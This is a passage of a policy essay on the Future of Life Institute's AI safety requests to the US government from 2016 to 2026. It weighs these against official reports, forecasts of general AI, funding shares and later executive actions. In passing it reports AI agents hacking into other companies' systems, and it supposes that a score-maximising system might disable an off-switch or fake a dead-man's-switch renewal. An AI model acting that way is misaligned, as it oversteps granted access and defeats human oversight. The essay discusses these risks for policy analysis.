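The fullest answer to FLI's research request is in the strategic plan, which a separate task force wrote under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder. Its fourth strategy, "Ensure the Safety and Security of AI Systems", gives four reasons why AI is hard to make safe. AI systems work in settings too complex to test fully, may change unpredictably as they learn, and depend on how people respond to them. The remaining reason is "goal misspecification", the problem FLI illustrated with King Midas.

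The task force wrote that AI safety and security needed additional investment, and it included "long-term AI safety and value-alignment" among the areas to fund. It gave this area one paragraph. The paragraph begins with "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and calls for research of four kinds:

- **Self-monitoring** would check that a system still behaves as its designers originally intended.
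- **Confinement** would keep a system from getting out while people are evaluating it.
- **Value learning** would let a system infer what its users want.
- **Stable values** would provably survive the system's changes to itself.

Value learning closely matches "values modeling" on FLI's list of 18 topics. Elsewhere in the strategy, the task force asked for work on explaining AI decisions, on verification, and on attackers who contaminate training data, all of which have counterparts on the list. But it left out logical uncertainty and corrigibility. Omitting corrigibility matters more, because values that survive every self-modification are dangerous if they were wrong to begin with, unless people can still correct the system.

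The two documents are consistent, because the committee that wanted long-term concerns to have little impact on policy had also favoured some research on them. Together they suggest that officials thought the subject was suitable for scientists to study but that it was too early for policymakers to take it up. The plan contained no budget and left each agency to set its own research agenda, so it was uncertain how much research would follow.

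### Did the submission make a difference?

The report names FLI once, as the source for the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which it describes as a meeting of experts to predict the future of their field. It does not mention FLI's submission. It cites only two individual responses, from DeepMind and Human Rights Watch, both in a footnote on autonomous weapons.

Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because other people were asking for the same things. The AAAI had told OSTP that a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" should be created and research in it funded. Speakers at the Pittsburgh workshop had also stressed the need to learn from safety engineering. Either is a more likely source for Recommendation 19 than FLI, which did not use the term. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could also have reached the report in many ways. Its first author spoke in Pittsburgh, several other speakers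 referred to it, and Google and X praised it in their responses.

FLI's earlier work appears more clearly in the strategic plan. In its chapter on ethics, the task force quoted the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter and credited FLI. It also cited the full article by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark in support of more investment in safety. The plan lists the public responses among its sources, so somebody on the task force may well have read FLI's. But the task force could have found both texts without the submission, since they were already public, and officials had ordered the plan on 15 June, before OSTP published its request. The paragraph on long-term safety also uses ideas absent from the submission, such as confinement. These may have come from a survey of responses to catastrophic AI risk, which the task force cited in the same footnote as the article by Russell and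 colleagues.

Neither document mentions the 5% minimum. Because this was FLI's most distinctive request, its inclusion would have been the best evidence that the submission itself had changed something.

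## Where the two positions parted, and what the following decade showed

### How soon General AI might arrive

John Holdren and Megan Smith called General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years but gave no figure. The survey in the same report implies a figure for that period. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, a researcher who thought General AI 50% likely by 2040 should have put the chance by 2036 at 1 − 2^(−20/24), or about 44%.

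Officials had some reason to discount the survey. The NSTC also cited a review of 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012, most of which put General AI no more than 20 years away. Such forecasts had been failing for half a century, but officials would still have had to discount the survey heavily to get from 44% to "very unlikely".

The 20-year forecast runs until October 2036, so it may still prove right. The milestones the NSTC wanted officials to watch are easier to check, and developers reached at least two of the three within ten years.

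Large language models rely on transfer learning. A model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. To do this well, it has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning, which it can then use for tasks that nobody trained it to do. Ordinary chatbots can now do everything in the National Science and Technology Council's example, from translating Chinese to writing Russian poetry.

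In June 2017, eight months after the report, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a type of neural network. Developers have since used it for text, images, speech and computer code, which had previously mostly needed separate methods.

Progress on broader, less structured tasks is more mixed. AI agents can carry out long software projects with little supervision. But developers don't seem to have built the NSTC's example, a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person.

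The NSTC had also thought an intelligence explosion far from certain. In its 2026 statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development. The statement attacked Anthropic, an AI company, but took much of its evidence from the company's own documents. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The company also wrote that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. FLI added that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had found evidence that development was going nearly twice as fast.

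A constant twofold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into five, but an intelligence explosion requires the speed-up itself to keep growing as the systems improve. Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, remained sceptical of such an explosion. In a January 2018 blog post, *Why the Singularity Is Not a Singularity*, he pointed out that even exponential growth never becomes infinite on any date. That is a good objection to the word "singularity", but people could still lose control of machines whose abilities were only doubling every year.

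The doubling is also a sign that General AI had not arrived. Thousands of copies of a system that could do everything a researcher does would probably speed up the work much more than that, unless a shortage of computers held them back.

Expert forecasts have shifted to earlier dates. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 28% by 2036, for a harder test than the NSTC's definition of General AI. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the group's survey of the year before, and the researchers answered before today's agents existed. "Very unlikely" was therefore already too confident given the evidence in 2023, and it looks worse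 now. Some of the main signs of General AI on the Obama administration's list appeared within a decade, though President Obama had expected the signs to appear over three to five decades.

### Whether the same policies suit both cases

People who took superintelligence seriously disagreed about the White House report when it came out. MIRI called the result "very promising" because the government had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and recommended research on it. Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, objected in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that officials had repeated a comparison between AI and mobile computing. He thought the evolution of the human brain was a better comparison, and suspected that officials had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming the public.

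Hibbard's complaint directly challenges the NSTC's claim that the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. The NSTC had recommended transparency about how certain federally funded state and local systems make decisions. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to look for powerful AI systems around the world, as it does for nuclear weapons. These measures would be excessive if AI mattered about as much as smartphones, but reasonable if it mattered as much as he expected.

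A similar test applies to FLI's 2016 requests. Suppose a policy costs *c* and brings a benefit *a* in any case, plus a further benefit *b* if superintelligence proves dangerous, which has probability *p*. The policy is worthwhile if *a* + *pb* > *c*.

For research on interpretability or robustness, *a* alone may exceed *c*, because people also need to understand and rely on ordinary AI products. The NSTC's claim holds for such research but not for measures against a race to superintelligence, which might slow useful work and would bring little benefit if there were nothing dangerous to race towards.

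The 5% minimum falls somewhere in between. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs $60 million a year, returns $50 million in better products, and is worth another $2 billion if the danger is real. It then pays for itself if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.5%. Somebody who puts that chance at 0.1% should reject the minimum, while the median researcher in the 2023 survey, who put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, should accept it.

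The best argument for FLI's side of the dispute is that research is slow. Researchers had told the government that major advances in computer science took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. The NSTC used this to argue for steady funding of AI in general, but it applies equally to safety. Work that began in 2016 might not have matured until 2031, so a government that waited for the milestones before funding safety research would probably have started too late.

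### How FLI's requests changed

OSTP asked for advice again in early 2025, for President Trump's AI Action Plan. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who had become FLI's chief government affairs officer, wrote its response. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) presented AI risk as a threat to the president's own power and called for substantial mandatory measures. The 5% minimum was not among the main proposals. FLI's statements in the autumn of 2026 went further.

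| Subject | 2016 | March 2025 | September–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very powerful AI | Research on aligning it | Moratorium on systems that might escape human control | An end to the drive for self-improving AI |
| Control | Research on corrigibility | Compulsory off-switches | Independent, binding oversight |
| Other countries | Cooperation to discourage races | Export controls on the most dangerous models | A deal that includes China and the United States |
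| Jobs | Research on the effects | A state-by-state count of the effects | An end to the "race-to-replace" |

A law can require an off-switch, but a system built to maximise a score still has a reason to disable it. Van Beek proposed regular tests and, for the most capable systems, a dead-man's switch, which stops the machine unless somebody keeps renewing permission. That is safer than an ordinary switch, but a sufficiently capable system might learn to fake the renewal. The law would therefore still depend on the corrigibility research that FLI had wanted in 2016.

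FLI's position on rivalry between countries has been less consistent. In 2016 it feared that a race would make developers careless. Van Beek wrote of "maintaining global dominance" and wanted the most dangerous models kept from adversaries, with no exception for open-source releases. He was probably writing to suit his audience. By September 2026 FLI was again asking for cooperation. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, urged governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. Some of the 2025 proposals might help, since chips that report their location and need regular licences could reveal treaty breaches as well as theft.

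FLI's goal on autonomous weapons has not changed since 2016. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a treaty that November.

FLI's attitude to developers changed most sharply. In 2016 it recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as a research agenda. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, now runs Anthropic. In the November statement, Anthony Aguirre, who had signed the 2016 submission, said that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and push for laws that make its competitors stop too. Amodei had written in September that such work "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Both men seem to see the danger, but they seem to disagree about whether a company that sees it should keep going while others do.

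### What the government did in 2025 and 2026

The Action Plan appeared on 23 July 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan's message was that regulation must not stifle innovation. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) noted the plan's emphasis on export controls and national security screening, which FLI had also wanted in some form. But the plan encouraged open models and did not include a moratorium or compulsory off-switches.

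It did call for investment in AI interpretability, control and robustness, with a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The wording is close to that of FLI's 5% request but omits the 5% figure. Officials under Obama and Trump both favoured such research despite having very different views of regulation, which is good evidence that this part of FLI's programme did not depend on believing in superintelligence.

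The administration moved some way towards oversight in 2026. In June Trump signed a cybersecurity-focused order that asks developers to let the government see advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes industry objections to the longer period.

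Then OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary White House accord. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their tools from getting into systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The one-page text left room for future laws.

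These events partly support the NSTC's advice to prepare for extreme risks by working on present ones. Officials who responded to hacking, a present risk, gained an early look at the most powerful models, which might also help them notice a more dangerous system. This early look is also the closest the government came to following the NSTC's recommendation that companies report when milestones are near.

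FLI's fear of AI races now looks better founded. Basu relayed a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This doesn't establish that the executives acted out of fear of competitors, but FLI had predicted this kind of behaviour.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the president's science adviser, Holdren's position in 2016, had 60 days to draft a legal definition. The new usage makes FLI's concern harder to express, because officials would use the same term for a translation app and a machine that exceeds people at everything. A "Super Intelligence Force" followed on 4 October under Jay Clayton,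 the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that it has no statutory authority.

Brakel argued that the companies could not be trusted to police themselves. He wanted governments to press them to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and keep the limits in place until researchers had worked out how to make it safe. Such limits would be costly and would make little sense if the long-term fears were unfounded. The NSTC's claim, which was about the near to medium term, was fairly accurate for the modest requests FLI made in 2016, but it did not describe the choice FLI was putting to governments ten years later.

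### Whether safety research got its 5%

The available figures are not enough to determine whether safety research ever received 5% of AI funding, because federal budget reports do not separate safety from other AI research and FLI did not specify which total the 5% applied to. If safety is defined narrowly, though, the government probably spent well below 5% of its AI funding on it.

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* put federal spending on AI research outside defence at $1.8 billion in 2023, so 5% would have been $90 million. That year the National Science Foundation made its first awards in a programme on safe learning systems. The awards totalled $10.9 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together these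 sums are little more than 1% of the 2023 total, and much of the institute's work was testing and guidance rather than research.

A broader definition would give a higher share. FLI's wording would include DARPA's large programme on explainable AI, which began in 2017, and the work on robustness and verification that other agencies funded.

Published research suggests a low share too. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles. The figure is only a rough guide to spending, since it leaves out companies' unpublished work and counts a cheap paper the same as an expensive one. By contrast, Andrew Critch of MIRI had told OSTP that computer security teams commonly spend a large fraction of their research and development time trying to break into their own systems.

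Federal spending has also become a small part of total spending on AI. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in September 2026. Much of that would pay for things other than research, but 5% of $30 billion is $1.5 billion, 25 times 5% of the government's 2016 AI research budget.

Companies can fairly reply that they now fund much of the safety research themselves. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. This was value learning, one of the topics for which FLI had wanted public money. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT more helpful, so a subject that FLI expected companies to neglect became very valuable to them because it improved a product. Companies have much less reason to fund research that might show they should not build their next product.

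Outsiders also find it hard to check what companies spend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, four times the share FLI had asked for. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised computing power.

Under Brakel's proposal, FLI's latest demand, developers would have to wait for the safety research before working on recursive self-improvement, however much that research cost and however long it took. This would not require measuring a share, as a 5% rule would. A 5% rule would also let developers make AI more capable as fast as they liked while safety researchers tried to keep up.
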